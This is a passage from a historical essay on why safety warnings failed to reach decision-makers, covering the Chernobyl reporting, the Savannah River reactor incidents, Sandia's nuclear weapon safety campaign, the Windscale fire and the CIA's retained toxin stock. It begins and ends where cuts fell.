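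The designer told the stations about this fault, at least at first, but the warning never got into the written instructions that operators worked from. Many who heard about the effect believed that the conditions for it would never occur. They may have found this easier to believe because the alternative was to alter every RBMK in the country.

A strong regulator might have forced the change. The Soviet regulator had approved the basic design even though it broke many of the country's own safety requirements, and the IAEA group found that the regulator was not independent and could not resist pressure to keep producing electricity. The group also wrote that information about the earlier events had reached regulators in some form, but that they had not grasped what it meant. So the warning probably reached the regulator, but it is unclear whether any minister heard it. The Politburo papers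 published so far on Chernobyl mostly date from the day of the accident onward, so they can't settle the question.

### What the Politburo heard and what it told the world

The first news to reach Moscow was wrong. It came from the station's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, through Vladimir Dolgikh, the Central Committee secretary responsible for energy. Dolgikh reported that the fire was out and the reactor undamaged, according to a Politburo member's diary in *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), a National Security Archive collection of Soviet documents. The Ministry of Energy's first written report repeated the mistake. It said that the fire had ended at 3:30 a.m., that the core was being cooled, and that health officials saw no need to evacuate the nearby town of Pripyat.

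Bryukhanov may have believed his own report, since hardly anyone at the station could have imagined that the reactor was destroyed. The radiation in the town was easier to measure. Vladimir Gubarev, a journalist who wrote a secret letter to the Central Committee after visiting, thought the situation there had been clear within an hour. He also found that local officials could do nothing without orders from Moscow. This made a false report especially harmful, because officials who could see the danger were waiting for instructions from misinformed superiors.

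The same day, Moscow sent a commission under Boris Shcherbina, a deputy prime minister, and the government's information soon improved. The evacuation of Pripyat began on the afternoon of 27 April, about a day and a half after the explosion. Before the end of the month, Dolgikh told the Politburo that the reactor was "practically destroyed".

From then on, political leaders knew a great deal and hid much of it. Secret minutes of 12 May record 10,198 people in hospital for examination or treatment, 345 of them with symptoms of radiation sickness. Four days earlier, the Health Ministry had raised the permitted radiation dose for the public tenfold, and in special cases fiftyfold. Alla Yaroshinskaya, the journalist and member of parliament who obtained the minutes, thinks the new limits explain why hospitals soon sent most of these people home. The timing is consistent with her explanation,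 but many of the patients may have been in hospital only as a precaution.

The Politburo argued about the causes of the accident on 3 July 1986, and representatives of the agencies tried to blame each other. Gorbachev attacked the heads of the nuclear industry and its scientists for bad decisions, such as putting power stations close to cities, although the Politburo itself had approved those decisions. He ended by ordering the removal of several ministers and lower officials, so the leadership evidently thought that the fault extended well beyond one night shift. But Gorbachev also criticised the scientists for being too independent and complained that the Party did not supervise their institutes closely enough, even though more independent reviewers might have prevented the accident.

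In August, Soviet experts gave an account abroad in which they put much more of the blame on the operators. Valery Legasov, a leading chemist, presented it to an IAEA meeting in Vienna. According to Nuclear Engineering International's summary, he acknowledged some weaknesses in the reactor, including the boiling effect, but argued that only flagrant violations of the rules could have turned them into a disaster. He did not mention the rods. Legasov may or may not have known about them, but the chief designer had known for three years.

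The IAEA's advisory group found Legasov's account plausible and did not look for another. Its first report, INSAG-1, repeated his list of violations. Like Meselson before he reached Sverdlovsk, the group depended on evidence the Soviet side had chosen.

This time outsiders found the gap within about a year, because the Soviet delegation had also handed over numbers. Some foreign analysts put these into their own models and could not reproduce the published power surge from boiling alone, so they looked for an additional cause and suggested the rods. Soviet experts first admitted the rods' effect at another conference in Vienna in 1987.

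In 1991 a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg reviewed the Chernobyl accident again, and the IAEA group used its findings in INSAG-7 the following year. INSAG-7 withdrew several of the charges that INSAG-1 had made against the operators. For example, INSAG-1 had accused them of breaking a ban on running the reactor below 700 megawatts. There had been no such ban, and the group had relied on what Soviet experts told it in conversation. The rules had also allowed the operators to switch off the emergency cooling system with the chief engineer's approval, which they had.

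The group still called the operators' critical actions "most ill judged". They had let the rod count fall below the limit and had changed the test plan on the spot when the reactor did not behave as expected. But the group put much more weight on the reactor's design and the Soviet regulatory system, and called it "reprehensible" that people had known about the rods for so long without fixing them.

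### The list at Savannah River

Chernobyl also made the American government look at its own military reactors. Energy Secretary John Herrington asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study them. He also closed a reactor at Hanford in Washington State because its design was similar to Chernobyl's. Savannah River had five reactors cooled and moderated by heavy water. By 1988 the three still in service were the country's only source of tritium, a form of hydrogen that makes nuclear warheads more powerful. Half of any tritium stock decays in about twelve years, so the military needed a constant supply.

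In 1985 a Du Pont supervisor, G. C. Ridgely, wrote a memorandum listing the 30 "reactor incidents of greatest significance" at the plant since 1957. He attributed many of them to "gross procedural violations". Physics Today's *Perils of Aging US Weapons Plants Stir Outrage and Fear* gives examples, including one from 1960 in which operators restarting a reactor let its power climb more than twelve times faster than the safe rate. In another memorandum, a retiring Du Pont engineer described how in 1965 a foreman tried to stop a leak by cutting off a reactor's cooling water, which might have caused a steam explosion. A senior supervisor stopped him, and the engineer wrote that this one trained man had prevented a disaster.

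*Source Rod Failure and Subsequent Decontamination* (Longtin 1973), Du Pont's own report, describes in detail what happened in K-reactor on 9 November 1970. A crew replacing parts of the reactor had lifted out a cluster of rods and left it hanging in the air. One rod contained antimony and beryllium and gave off neutrons for checking the instruments. It was so radioactive that it heated itself. The crew had done the same job with five other clusters without trouble, but this time a part would not fit and the rods hung there for about 22 minutes. After about 14 minutes, the neutron source's aluminium casing melted, releasing 80,000 curies of radioactivity into the room.

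A high-radiation alarm went off between 5:00 and 5:30 in the morning. Someone silenced it, and staff did not investigate until about 8:00, after the next shift had arrived. Staff had noticed another high reading during the night but did not at first understand the cause. When they checked the room, one instrument showed about 220 roentgens an hour, enough to give a person a fatal dose within a few hours. The building's filters worked, and almost nothing escaped outside. The cleanup took 850 people three months, and Longtin reports that none of them received an excessive dose.

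From 1973 anyone could buy Longtin's report on the accident from a government office in Virginia for three dollars. But *Savannah River Site*, an encyclopedia article, wrongly describes the rod as a fuel element, which would have made the melting much more serious.

### Ten days in August 1988

Ridgely's list did not include the event that led Congress to get involved. J. Dexter Peach, an official at the congressional auditor GAO, described that event almost hour by hour in testimony that autumn (Peach (1988), in *Ineffective Management and Oversight of DOE's P-Reactor at Savannah River*).

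P-reactor had been shut down since April for earthquake-resistance checks that should have taken two weeks but took four months. The core already held 70% of the tritium the reactor was meant to make. Tritium decays into helium-3, which strongly absorbs neutrons. Nobody at Du Pont or the Energy Department calculated how much helium would build up, though anyone who had thought of it could have.

On 7 August the operators began raising the control rods. A Du Pont engineer had predicted the rod position at which the chain reaction would sustain itself, but it did so only after they had raised the rods much farther. Something in the core was absorbing far more neutrons than the engineer had allowed for. The gap between the prediction and the result was about four dollars of reactivity. (American reactor engineers call the $\beta$ of the Chernobyl figures a dollar.) If this much reactivity had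 suddenly returned to the core, it would have damaged the reactor before anyone could stop the surge. The gap was about one and a half times the plant's previous largest, and almost three times the unexplained gap that would have forced a commercial reactor to shut down.

The supervisor and the engineer discussed the gap briefly and carried on. That evening the supervisor mentioned it to Du Pont's operations superintendent, who saw no safety problem because he knew of no way for so much reactivity to disappear and then return. By the early hours of 9 August the reactor could not hold its power, and the operators shut it down.

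News of the missed prediction travelled slowly, as the times in Peach's testimony show.

| Who learned of it | When | Delay after the start of the reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Du Pont's operations superintendent | 7 August, 7 p.m. | 7 hours |
| The Energy Department's field office at the plant | 9 August, 7 a.m. | 43 hours |
| The chairman of the department's outside advisory committee | About 16 August, from a newspaper reporter | About 9 days |

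The field office found out and let Du Pont restart the reactor on the same day. Du Pont had blamed the helium, which explained only about half of the gap. The field office did not learn the full size of the gap until 15 August. The head of its safety branch told GAO that his staff had neither the expertise nor the resources to check Du Pont's analysis. Headquarters had its own safety representatives at the plant, but the field office forgot to invite them to the meeting where Du Pont gave its explanation.

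The safety staff from Washington then recommended closing the reactor. The assistant secretary in charge of safety told GAO that he had agreed and asked for a shutdown order, but his team did not know that he agreed. They thought the rest of the department had settled on sending Du Pont a stern letter, felt "backed in a corner", and withdrew their recommendation. The assistant secretary then dropped the order because his team no longer supported it. The reactor shut down on 17 August, on Du Pont's recommendation, after the letter arrived.

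Peach was clear that the reactor had never been out of control and that nobody had been in danger. Forrest Remick, vice chairman of the plant's safety advisory committee, was much more impatient with the press in *No "Runaway," No Cover-Up at Savannah River* (1988). He compared the "power surge" in the headlines to a car's cruise control drifting from 50 to 51 miles an hour. He was right about the surge, a small rise in power on 10 August that an operator corrected within seconds. But in the article he doesn't answer Peach's main complaint, which was that on 7 August the staff kept raising the power of a reactor they did not understand.

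### Where did the reports stop?

Robert Alvarez was then investigating the failed restart for a Senate committee. He recalls (Alvarez 2022, in *Savannah River*) that somebody slipped him a copy of the list of thirty incidents after he interviewed safety experts from the Energy Department. The committee made the list a centrepiece of a hearing the next day, 30 September 1988, and The New York Times then ran stories on the nuclear weapons plants for about three months.

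The people involved then said that others had failed to pass on the news. Du Pont's chairman, Richard Heckert, said that the company had dutifully reported its mishaps to the regional federal offices, and called the criticism "a bum rap". Glenn Seaborg, who had chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plant until the mid-1970s, did not recall hearing about many of the incidents. Robert Seamans, who ran the agency that replaced it, guessed that local managers and officials had kept quiet. He thought they might not have wanted to worry their superiors, frighten the neighbours or suggest that the plant could not make enough plutonium and tritium.

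Remick denied that there had been a cover-up. He said the plant had sent the department daily and monthly reports, as well as reports on reactor incidents every six months for twenty years. Ridgely's list existed because the safety advisory committee had wanted the plant to learn from its past. Du Pont showed it to that committee in 1986 and later to a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. A catalogue entry for the Academy's October 1986 briefings lists the reactors' operating history among the subjects.

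Remick's and Seaborg's accounts fit together quite well, although Remick was defending a plant he helped to oversee and Seaborg was recalling events from nearly twenty years earlier. Du Pont's reports left the plant and reached the government's regional office, and Physics Today also concluded that apparently only local and regional managers knew about the incidents. Most likely, the supervising body filtered the reports, perhaps without anyone deciding to hide them.

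Du Pont shares some of the blame. In August 1988 it was still deciding for itself which events were unusual enough to report, and the field office told the company its threshold was too high. Officials learned of the 10 August power rise only by reading the company's daily report the next morning.

Headquarters had less excuse than Seaborg's answer might suggest, because even if it didn't know about individual incidents, it had known for years about the weaknesses behind them. In 1981 a department task force concluded that the government relied too heavily on its contractors for safety, and recommended better training for the Savannah River operators. The department's safety office repeated the recommendation about training in 1986. In October 1987 the National Research Council committee reported a backlog of about 200 incidents that nobody had fully explained. When P-reactor failed to start,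 Du Pont was still developing the training programme, and Peach found that "higher priority work" had delayed it.

### The same arrangement in two countries

In both countries, the organisations that produced the electricity or the tritium also largely decided whether production was safe. Mirshak (1973), in *Defense-in-Depth in Reactor Safety*, described the system at Savannah River to an IAEA symposium with some pride. One Du Pont division ran the reactors, another checked its limits and procedures, and specialists read the incident reports. The Atomic Energy Commission also reviewed the procedures, but the specialists and the auditors worked for Du Pont. Congress had decided in the early 1950s to keep military reactors separate from civilian ones, so the civilian regulator had no authority over the plant. The Energy Department regulated itself, and Herrington admitted in 1988 that its managers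 and the plant's operators had become "too cozy".

The pressure came from the government's demand for weapons material rather than from profit, since Du Pont took no fee for running the plant. Herrington conceded that officials had often overlooked safety to keep to production schedules. In 1989, congressional investigators said secrecy had helped create this attitude, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Secrecy Criticized*. Secrecy also kept useful knowledge out of the plant. Remick, who otherwise defended it, thought security restrictions were one reason the plant had fallen behind the outside world on safety. Similarly, nobody told Chernobyl's operators about Leningrad.

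A Soviet court sentenced Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who oversaw the test, to ten years in prison, and he served three. But no top official was ever prosecuted, as Yaroshinskaya complains in The Moscow Times' *Chernobyl's Dirty Secrets*. Even in December 1991, when she was a member of the Soviet parliament and had the Politburo's minutes in her own safe, a security official would not let her copy them. She used a photocopier at the newspaper *Izvestiya* instead, then kept one of the originals and put the copy in its place.

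American critics had an easier time, though their superiors could still withhold a report. William Lawless, an Energy Department engineer at Savannah River, wrote an unclassified paper criticising how the plant stored nuclear waste. The Christian Science Monitor's *DOE and its own nuclear waste* reports that his superiors never declared it final, which in effect kept it from the public. One of them replied that the information was too old and that Du Pont had already adopted some of the recommendations. Alvarez, then working for an environmental group, needed a couple of years and a lawyer's help to get several thousand pages from the department under the Freedom of Information Act.

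Congress had done little about Savannah River for three decades. Remick accused it of refusing money for problems it knew about, and of helping to break up the bodies that once supervised the plant. But once legislators had Ridgely's list, they could publish it, and officials had to answer in public. The Los Angeles Times' *Steps for 'Rectifying Past Sins' to Delay Restart of A-Plant* records that within weeks a senior Energy Department official spoke of a "moral obligation to rectify past sins", and the national security adviser, Colin Powell, had briefed President Reagan. That year Congress also created an independent board to oversee safety at the military's nuclear plants. The department planned to have K-reactor running again by early 1989. It spent about $1.5 billion on repairs and modernisation, but in March 1993 it announced that the reactor would stay shut (Lippman 1993, *Savannah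 River Reactor to Stay Shut; 1,200 Layoffs Set*).

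## Why did warnings about unsafe nuclear weapons take two decades to bring action?

Reports of problems at Savannah River mostly got no further than a regional office, but hundreds of officials heard the warnings from engineers at Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. From 1974 the engineers told their own managers, the Atomic Energy Commission, the Defense Department and eventually a senator that many older bombs and missiles might explode in a fire or a plane crash. The Air Force still kept one of these weapon types on alert bombers until June 1990.

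### What an accident could do

A nuclear weapon has a core of plutonium or uranium surrounded by ordinary high explosive. If a crash or fire sets off the explosive at one point, it usually scatters plutonium dust without causing a nuclear explosion. If stray electricity reaches the firing circuits, the weapon could in principle produce a full nuclear explosion.

Accidents in the 1960s scattered plutonium and, in one case, nearly caused a nuclear explosion. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs of about four megatons each. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through almost all of its normal arming sequence as it fell. According to the National Security Archive (2022), which published Sandia's reports on the crash, it didn't explode because one switch was set to "safe". Bombers also crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near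 Thule in Greenland in 1968, and both times the high explosive in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium.

After Thule, Carl Walske, chairman of the Defense Department's committee for dealing with the Atomic Energy Commission, issued stricter safety criteria. Earlier requirements typically capped the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion at one in a million, without saying whether this meant per weapon, per year or per accident. If it meant per weapon, a stockpile of about 10,000 weapons carried a total risk of one in a hundred. Walske's limit for normal storage and handling was one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime, which reduced the total risk to one in 100,000. For a warhead in an accident, the limit was one in a million per accident. Walske told the commission that he did not expect the new limits to make weapons slower or more expensive to develop.

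Sandia's engineers soon found they could not show that older weapons met the accident limit. A group under Stan Spray burned, crushed and baked weapon parts to see how they failed. Circuit boards that normally block electricity could conduct it once charred. Solder that was supposed to melt and break a circuit could flow back and reconnect it.

By 1972 the engineers had a design that did not depend on predicting all this. It kept the firing parts behind a barrier, with a switch they called the strong link, which would close only on receiving a pattern of pulses that a fire or short circuit was very unlikely to produce. They also included a weak link, an essential part that would fail early in a fire, disabling the weapon before the barrier gave way. With the Los Alamos laboratory, they also recommended a type of explosive that was much harder to set off by accident.

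### The Fowler letter

In 1965 Tom Brumleve, an engineer at Sandia's California site, wrote a paper calling for safety reforms. A manager named Don Cotter withdrew it and told Brumleve to come back with specific cases. Brumleve did, but Robert Peurifoy, by then his department manager, declined to approve the new version for publication because it did not seem to support its conclusions. Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973, read the accident reports and was frightened by them. By late 1973 Cotter had moved to the Pentagon and taken over Walske's committee, so he would be one of the main people Peurifoy had to persuade.

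Peurifoy first had to persuade Sandia. When the laboratory's top managers heard the case for refitting old weapons in February 1974, some were indifferent and others opposed it. The opponents argued that a refit would imply Sandia's earlier work had been imperfect, that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money would be better spent on research. In April, Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, took the case to Major General Ernest Graves, head of the weapons programme at the Atomic Energy Commission, who listened but took no action.

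On 15 November 1974 Fowler put the warning in writing in a letter to Graves, reprinted in Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* (1985). Fowler explained that designers had expected most of these weapons to stay in storage except for brief trips between sites, but in the early 1960s the military began keeping many of them on alert aircraft. He concluded that every type of aircraft-delivered weapon in the stockpile fell short of the newer accident requirements, and he mentioned "many prearming incidents" in which safety switches had moved when they should not have. He proposed retiring or refitting seven types over the next decade and replacing four others. Until then, Sandia wanted someone to tell the secretary of defense about the risk, and the military to keep these weapons on alert only where national security absolutely required it.

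The letter was secret, and its twelve listed copies went to the commission and its laboratories, with none to the Defense Department or Congress. Cotter soon learned of it anyway, and some people at the Pentagon called it "the Halloween letter" because of the shock it had given him. Peurifoy later said it caused so much anger because officials could no longer plausibly deny that they knew.

### Five thousand people briefed

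The government responded with studies. Meanwhile, Spray began showing officials a board of burned weapon parts to explain how the safety devices could fail. Cotter and Graves were among the first to see it. William Stevens, who headed Sandia's nuclear safety department, wrote in a history of the laboratory's safety work that Cotter and Graves "reacted so angrily" that their comments made no sense. The National Security Archive requested this history in 2014 and published it, with parts still blacked out, in 2022.

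Stevens estimated that Sandia had briefed some 5,000 people by 1990. The campaign was narrower than this total suggests, because only about 800 of the 2,200 people briefed by mid-1985 came from outside Sandia. A list of senior officials briefed at the laboratory includes no member of Congress before January 1988.

New weapons did become safer. Peurifoy refused to sign the release of any new bomb or warhead without the new safety devices, and the first bombs to have them entered the stockpile in 1976. He had no such power over weapons the services already held. In 1978 the Energy Department, which had taken over the commission's weapons work, proposed a programme to refit or retire those weapons. James Wade, Cotter's successor, replied in March 1979 that he strongly supported the goal but new weapons should come first. He put off a decision on the warhead of the SRAM, a short-range missile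 carried by bombers, until the Air Force had finished a safety review and a study of a possible successor. Sandia National Laboratories reprinted Wade's reply along with Fowler's letter.

Even the refits that Wade accepted went slowly. The Army took about a year to respond to a joint study of one of its warheads, and by then Sandia had committed most of its engineers to other work. A refit of the B28, the bomb that worried Sandia most, began in 1984 and stopped a year later because the money ran out.

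In September 1980 a B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The wind blew the flames away from the weapons. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory told a closed Senate hearing in 1988 that if the wind had blown the other way, the result would probably have been worse than Chernobyl.

### Why each official could decline

Two departments shared responsibility for the weapons. The Energy Department designed, built and paid for warheads, while the armed services kept them and decided which to load onto aircraft. Sandia could only advise. Energy officials could avoid a dispute by treating deployed weapons as the military's responsibility, and generals could leave the wiring to the Energy Department. Congress created a joint council in 1986 to settle such matters, but the Defense Department held two of its three seats. Only acting officials filled the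 Energy Department's seat for most of the first three and a half years.

The division also meant that the Defense Department's warheads came out of another department's budget, and Peurifoy complained that Defense treated them as "free goods". In the 1970s he had served on a study that advised against making Defense pay for them, and according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Tribute preview* (2019), he later called that advice a mistake. Refitting just the two most common Air Force bombs would have cost an estimated $360 million, and military planners objected that refits would leave less money for new weapons.

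Officials could also justify delay by saying that the old weapons would soon be gone. Sandia's managers said so in 1974, and Air Force officers were still saying so in the late 1980s. But in 1989 the SRAM's planned successor was still years away, and President George H. W. Bush cancelled the new missile in 1991.

Secrecy made it harder for anyone else to object. The armed services did not tell weapon designers about many of the accidents, and in the mid-1970s they reportedly stopped telling Peurifoy about new ones. A Sandia engineer worked full-time on a Joint Chiefs of Staff study of the stockpile's safety and control, but Sandia never received the results. Legislators could not ask about a secret letter they had never heard of. In 1977, Congress also abolished its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had its own expert staff.

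### The services' doubts

The armed services had good reason to doubt the laboratories' promises that a new device would make a weapon safer without making it less reliable. In the mid-1960s, a new safety mechanism had left the Navy with almost no confidence that one type of submarine warhead would work, and after years of attempted repairs it had to replace them all.

Serious accidents had also become rare. By one count there were 31 between 1950 and 1968 but only one in the next two decades, probably largely because the Air Force stopped flying nuclear weapons on routine alert after the Thule accident. The yearly risk of an accidental nuclear explosion is roughly the number of weapons caught in serious accidents each year multiplied by the chance that any one of them explodes. The Air Force had reduced the first number, and officers complained that they got no credit for this under the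 safety standards.

Sandia's engineers worried that an accident could detonate one of the older weapons, but they said nobody could calculate the probability because burned circuits behave too unpredictably. Robert Barker, the Pentagon's senior official for nuclear weapons in the late 1980s, insisted on numbers. As long as neither side changed its position, the Pentagon could ask for another study and the engineers could say it would not settle the question.

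In 1990, the Livermore physicist Kidder replied to a congressman's questions in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, which called the weapons' nuclear safety record "perfect". None had caused an accidental nuclear explosion, but this was weak evidence about $p$. Stevens found in the records that fires had directly reached 23 weapons without causing a nuclear explosion. If each weapon had independently had a one-in-ten chance of exploding, there would still have been about a 9% chance of no explosions ($0.9^{23} \approx 0.09$). The record therefore could not rule out a risk 100,000 times Walske's limit, although it gave no reason to think the risk was that high.

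It would also have been reasonable to suspect the laboratories of inventing work for themselves. This is less likely in Peurifoy's case, because after he retired he opposed spending $10 billion to $15 billion on rebuilding a bomb that, he said, nobody had shown to be broken. Still, most of the detailed testimony about the dispute comes from Sandia. The National Security Archive praises Stevens's history but notes that a complete one would need more from the military commands and the two departments' headquarters.

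The main objection to taking the SRAM off alert bombers was military readiness, because a crew that has to take off within minutes cannot use a missile in storage. The services' doubts about expensive new hardware do not explain why it stayed on the bombers, since removing it needed only an order, which Sandia had in effect asked for in 1974. The order became easier to give in 1990, perhaps because readiness mattered less as the Cold War was ending.

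### How the warning reached the top

In February 1988 Peurifoy asked the acting head of the Energy Department's weapons programme to bring the joint council to Sandia for a briefing, but got no answer. The next month Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, raised the matter with the department's undersecretary. The undersecretary agreed that both the energy secretary and the defense secretary should have heard about it, but told Welber to take it up with the same acting head.

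That year the department hired Gordon Moe, a consultant who had worked at Sandia and in the White House, to lead a review of how it managed weapon safety. Moe's panel reported in July that attention to safety had waned, using the SRAM warhead as a main example. Moe briefed officials in both departments, and again nothing happened. To preserve good relations, Welber softened the wording of his last letter on the subject and sent it to the acting head rather than anyone more senior, but he received no reply.

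In March 1989 Peurifoy arranged for Sandia's lawyers to examine whether the laboratory had done enough to make its concerns known. They concluded that it had met its formal obligations and had even gone outside the usual channels, but the energy secretary still did not know about the problem.

Senator John Glenn of Ohio visited Sandia on 26 April 1989, while he was in New Mexico to campaign for a colleague. Peurifoy briefed him for half an hour on weapon safety. Glenn asked what the new energy secretary, James Watkins, thought, and Peurifoy said Watkins had not been told. Glenn was about to travel with Watkins and promised to raise it. Watkins then summoned Moe, who wanted Peurifoy there too. Peurifoy's superior would not approve the travel money, and Sandia's new president, Albert Narath, wanted him at a staff meeting, but Narath eventually let him go.

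Energy Secretary Watkins learned of the warnings more than fourteen years after Fowler's letter, because of a senator's campaign trip. He took the matter to Defense Secretary Dick Cheney, which led to yet another study. Officials in the two departments also argued over whether the president's annual report on weapon safety should mention the SRAM, which delayed the report by more than three months.

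In May 1990 senators questioned the heads of the weapons laboratories, who unanimously recommended taking the SRAM off alert bombers. The Roanoke Times (1990), carrying a Washington Post story, reported that their testimony was impromptu and seemed to surprise both departments. The Post then reported that the Pentagon had decided to leave the missiles on the bombers. In June, Cheney ordered them removed while the study continued. The study used the kind of calculation Barker had asked for, and its findings in July supported the engineers. Cheney made the ban permanent in December.

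That month a panel of three physicists appointed by the House Armed Services Committee published *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990). They warned that accidents could scatter dangerous amounts of plutonium "or even generate a nuclear yield". They also found that, for some warheads, the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion was greater than experts had believed, and they were concerned that problems known for at least a decade had not been addressed. Their report was the first broad, unclassified account of nuclear weapon safety that the public could easily get.

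In July 1991 Kidder gave Congress a more detailed assessment that graded the safety of each type of weapon. The journal Science & Global Security reprinted the grades in *Nuclear warhead safety* (1991). Of 30 types, three received an A, seven a B, eight some form of C, and twelve a D, the lowest grade. The grades covered the risk of scattering plutonium as well as the risk of a nuclear explosion, so a D did not necessarily mean that a nuclear explosion was likely. The United States later retired many of the problem weapons, according to *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a review by the Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group.

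Nuclear Watch New Mexico says it took twelve years to get the last unsafe weapons off alert. It took nearly sixteen years counting from Fowler's letter, and about two decades counting from Spray's first experiments.

### Windscale, 1957

A leader can also learn of an accident quickly and still keep the details from legislators. In October 1957 a fire broke out in one of the two reactors that made plutonium for British bombs at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had a frank report on the causes within about three weeks, but the public did not see it for thirty years.

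Like the Chernobyl reactor, the Windscale reactors used graphite to slow neutrons. The neutrons knock carbon atoms in the graphite out of place, which stores energy. Operators had to warm the graphite from time to time to release that energy safely. On 8 October they thought a release was dying out and heated the core a second time. Two days later they found uranium fuel burning, and on 11 October they began putting the fire out with water. Because radioactive iodine had settled on nearby pastures, the authorities banned milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland.

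Sir William Penney, who had led the design of Britain's first atomic bomb, chaired an inquiry that reported on 26 October. It found that the operators had applied the second heating too soon and too fast, but also that the reactor's instruments were unsuitable for the job and that the staff had no adequate written instructions for it.

Macmillan wrote in his diary that he admired the report's honesty, but he did not want the Americans to read it. He had just won President Eisenhower's support for sharing nuclear weapons secrets with Britain again, and Congress still had to change the law. Its members might have voted against the change if they had read how poorly prepared Windscale had been.

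On 8 November he instead gave Parliament a White Paper, in which he admitted that the instruments had been inadequate and that the staff had made errors of judgement, partly because of weak organisation. Macmillan withheld the detailed evidence that members of Parliament would have needed to judge the site, or his summary, for themselves, but he did not hide the fire or invent a cause for it.

The United States and Britain signed their agreement on nuclear weapons in July 1958. The British government released Penney's report in January 1988, under the rule that opened most official papers after thirty years.

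## What did governments outside the Soviet Union miss in their own biological laboratories?

The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme behind censors and the KGB. In the United States, Congress could call witnesses and newspapers could print what they found. Even so, CIA officers kept a banned poison for five years without their director's knowledge, and an Army laboratory unknowingly sent live anthrax to other laboratories for more than a decade. In South Africa, a committee of generals paid for a secret poisons programme it did not understand. At the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), news of an influenza accident took almost seven weeks to reach the director, although nobody there seems to have been trying to hide it.

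### The poison in the CIA storeroom

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the disposal of American stocks. On 14 February 1970 he extended the order to toxins, which are poisons that living things produce, and allowed only what defensive research needed. Six days later a secret memorandum setting out the policy went to the heads of the departments concerned, including Richard Helms, the director of the CIA.

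Since 1952 the Army's biological laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland had developed and stored poisons for the CIA. Only two or three CIA officers at a time were cleared to know about this work, according to the Church Committee's *Unauthorized Storage of Toxic Agents* (1976), the record of three days of Senate hearings. Nixon may not have known about the CIA's stock when he gave the order. Helms did not recall mentioning it to the officials who reviewed biological weapons policy for the president, and said the agency would not normally have shared such a secret with a study group. He also couldn't remember telling Nixon or the national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, though he thought Nixon might have heard of the work while vice president in the 1950s.

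Helms and Thomas Karamessines, who ran the CIA's covert operations, agreed that they had to obey the order. Karamessines gave the instruction in person to Sidney Gottlieb, the head of the technical division, who later told him it had been carried out. But Nathan Gordon, who headed the branch that handled the poisons, testified that none of his superiors had told him to destroy them. He had read about the president's policy in the newspapers and worked out for himself what it covered. When the committee's chairman, Senator Frank Church, asked Helms who had told him the toxins were gone, Helms said he had read about it in the newspapers too, "in addition to everything else".

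Gordon had dictated a draft memorandum to Helms on 16 February 1970. In it he pointed out that the CIA's stock did not appear on Fort Detrick's inventory, and offered to move the stock to a private research centre if the director wanted to keep it. Helms and Karamessines both testified that they never saw the draft. Instead, about 11 grams of shellfish toxin went from Fort Detrick to a CIA storeroom, enough by the agency's own estimate to kill at least 14,000 people. The branch chief said he had decided to keep the toxin after talking to the officer who ran the project, because it was so expensive and difficult to produce that destroying it made no sense. He and the officer agreed that they had told nobody else, not even their immediate superior.

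Gordon argued that the order did not cover this toxin and in any case applied to the Defense Department. He also said he would have destroyed the stock if anyone had shown him the order. This is hard to accept in full, because his draft memorandum discussed the president's decision and treated keeping the stock as a choice for the director. But he probably never saw the order itself. Helms explained that the White House had strictly limited who could read secret documents, and he doubted that this one had gone any further than Karamessines. Restrictions on access to secret information had already kept the president from hearing about the stock, and they then kept his written instructions from the people who had to carry them out.

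William Colby, a later CIA director, repeatedly told staff to report anything questionable in the agency's past. In late April 1975 an officer mentioned the Fort Detrick project. Investigators searched the CIA's storerooms, and on 20 May they found the toxin in a vault about eight feet by ten. Helms had never sent anyone to look there. He told the senators he had known Karamessines and Gottlieb for many years and had no reason to think they would mislead him. He may have been right about both, since the concealment seems to have begun below Gottlieb, who could have passed on a false assurance in good faith.

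Once Colby knew, the CIA immediately told the White House and the chairmen of its four oversight committees, and it told the Church Committee by mid-June.

The senators could not find any written order from 1970 for CIA staff to report what poisons they held or to destroy them. Colby said that the agency's officers wrote down very little about sensitive work in those years. Helms said that he gave oral orders "constantly" and that a secret service would stop functioning if it had to write everything down. The toxin project had few records to destroy, so its missing paperwork is a separate matter from the scandal over MKULTRA, the CIA's research on controlling human behaviour. Gottlieb had MKULTRA's records destroyed in January 1973 on Helms's spoken instructions. After his first day of testimony, Colby wrote to the Church Committee to clarify that when he spoke of destroyed records, he had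 been thinking of the agency's drug and chemical work in general.

The Church Committee's final report also found that the CIA had waived its normal administrative controls for chemical and biological programmes in order to protect their secrecy. As a result, its lawyers, auditors and inspector general could not supervise these programmes properly, and some of the agency's most dangerous work received less internal review than its routine work.

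### The generals and Project Coast

In 1981 the armed forces of apartheid South Africa began a secret chemical and biological programme called Project Coast. It was officially meant to defend against chemical and biological weapons and find better ways to control crowds. In practice it concentrated on poisons for assassinating the government's opponents and on chemicals unsuitable for their stated use, according to Gould and Folb's *Project Coast*. Wouter Basson, a military doctor, ran the programme through front companies, which looked like private businesses but did the military's work with its money.

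A committee of senior officers was supposed to supervise him. It included the chief of the defence force, the heads of intelligence, counter-intelligence and finance, and the surgeon general, D. P. Knobel. Once the companies were running, it met once a year to approve the budget and otherwise only in emergencies.

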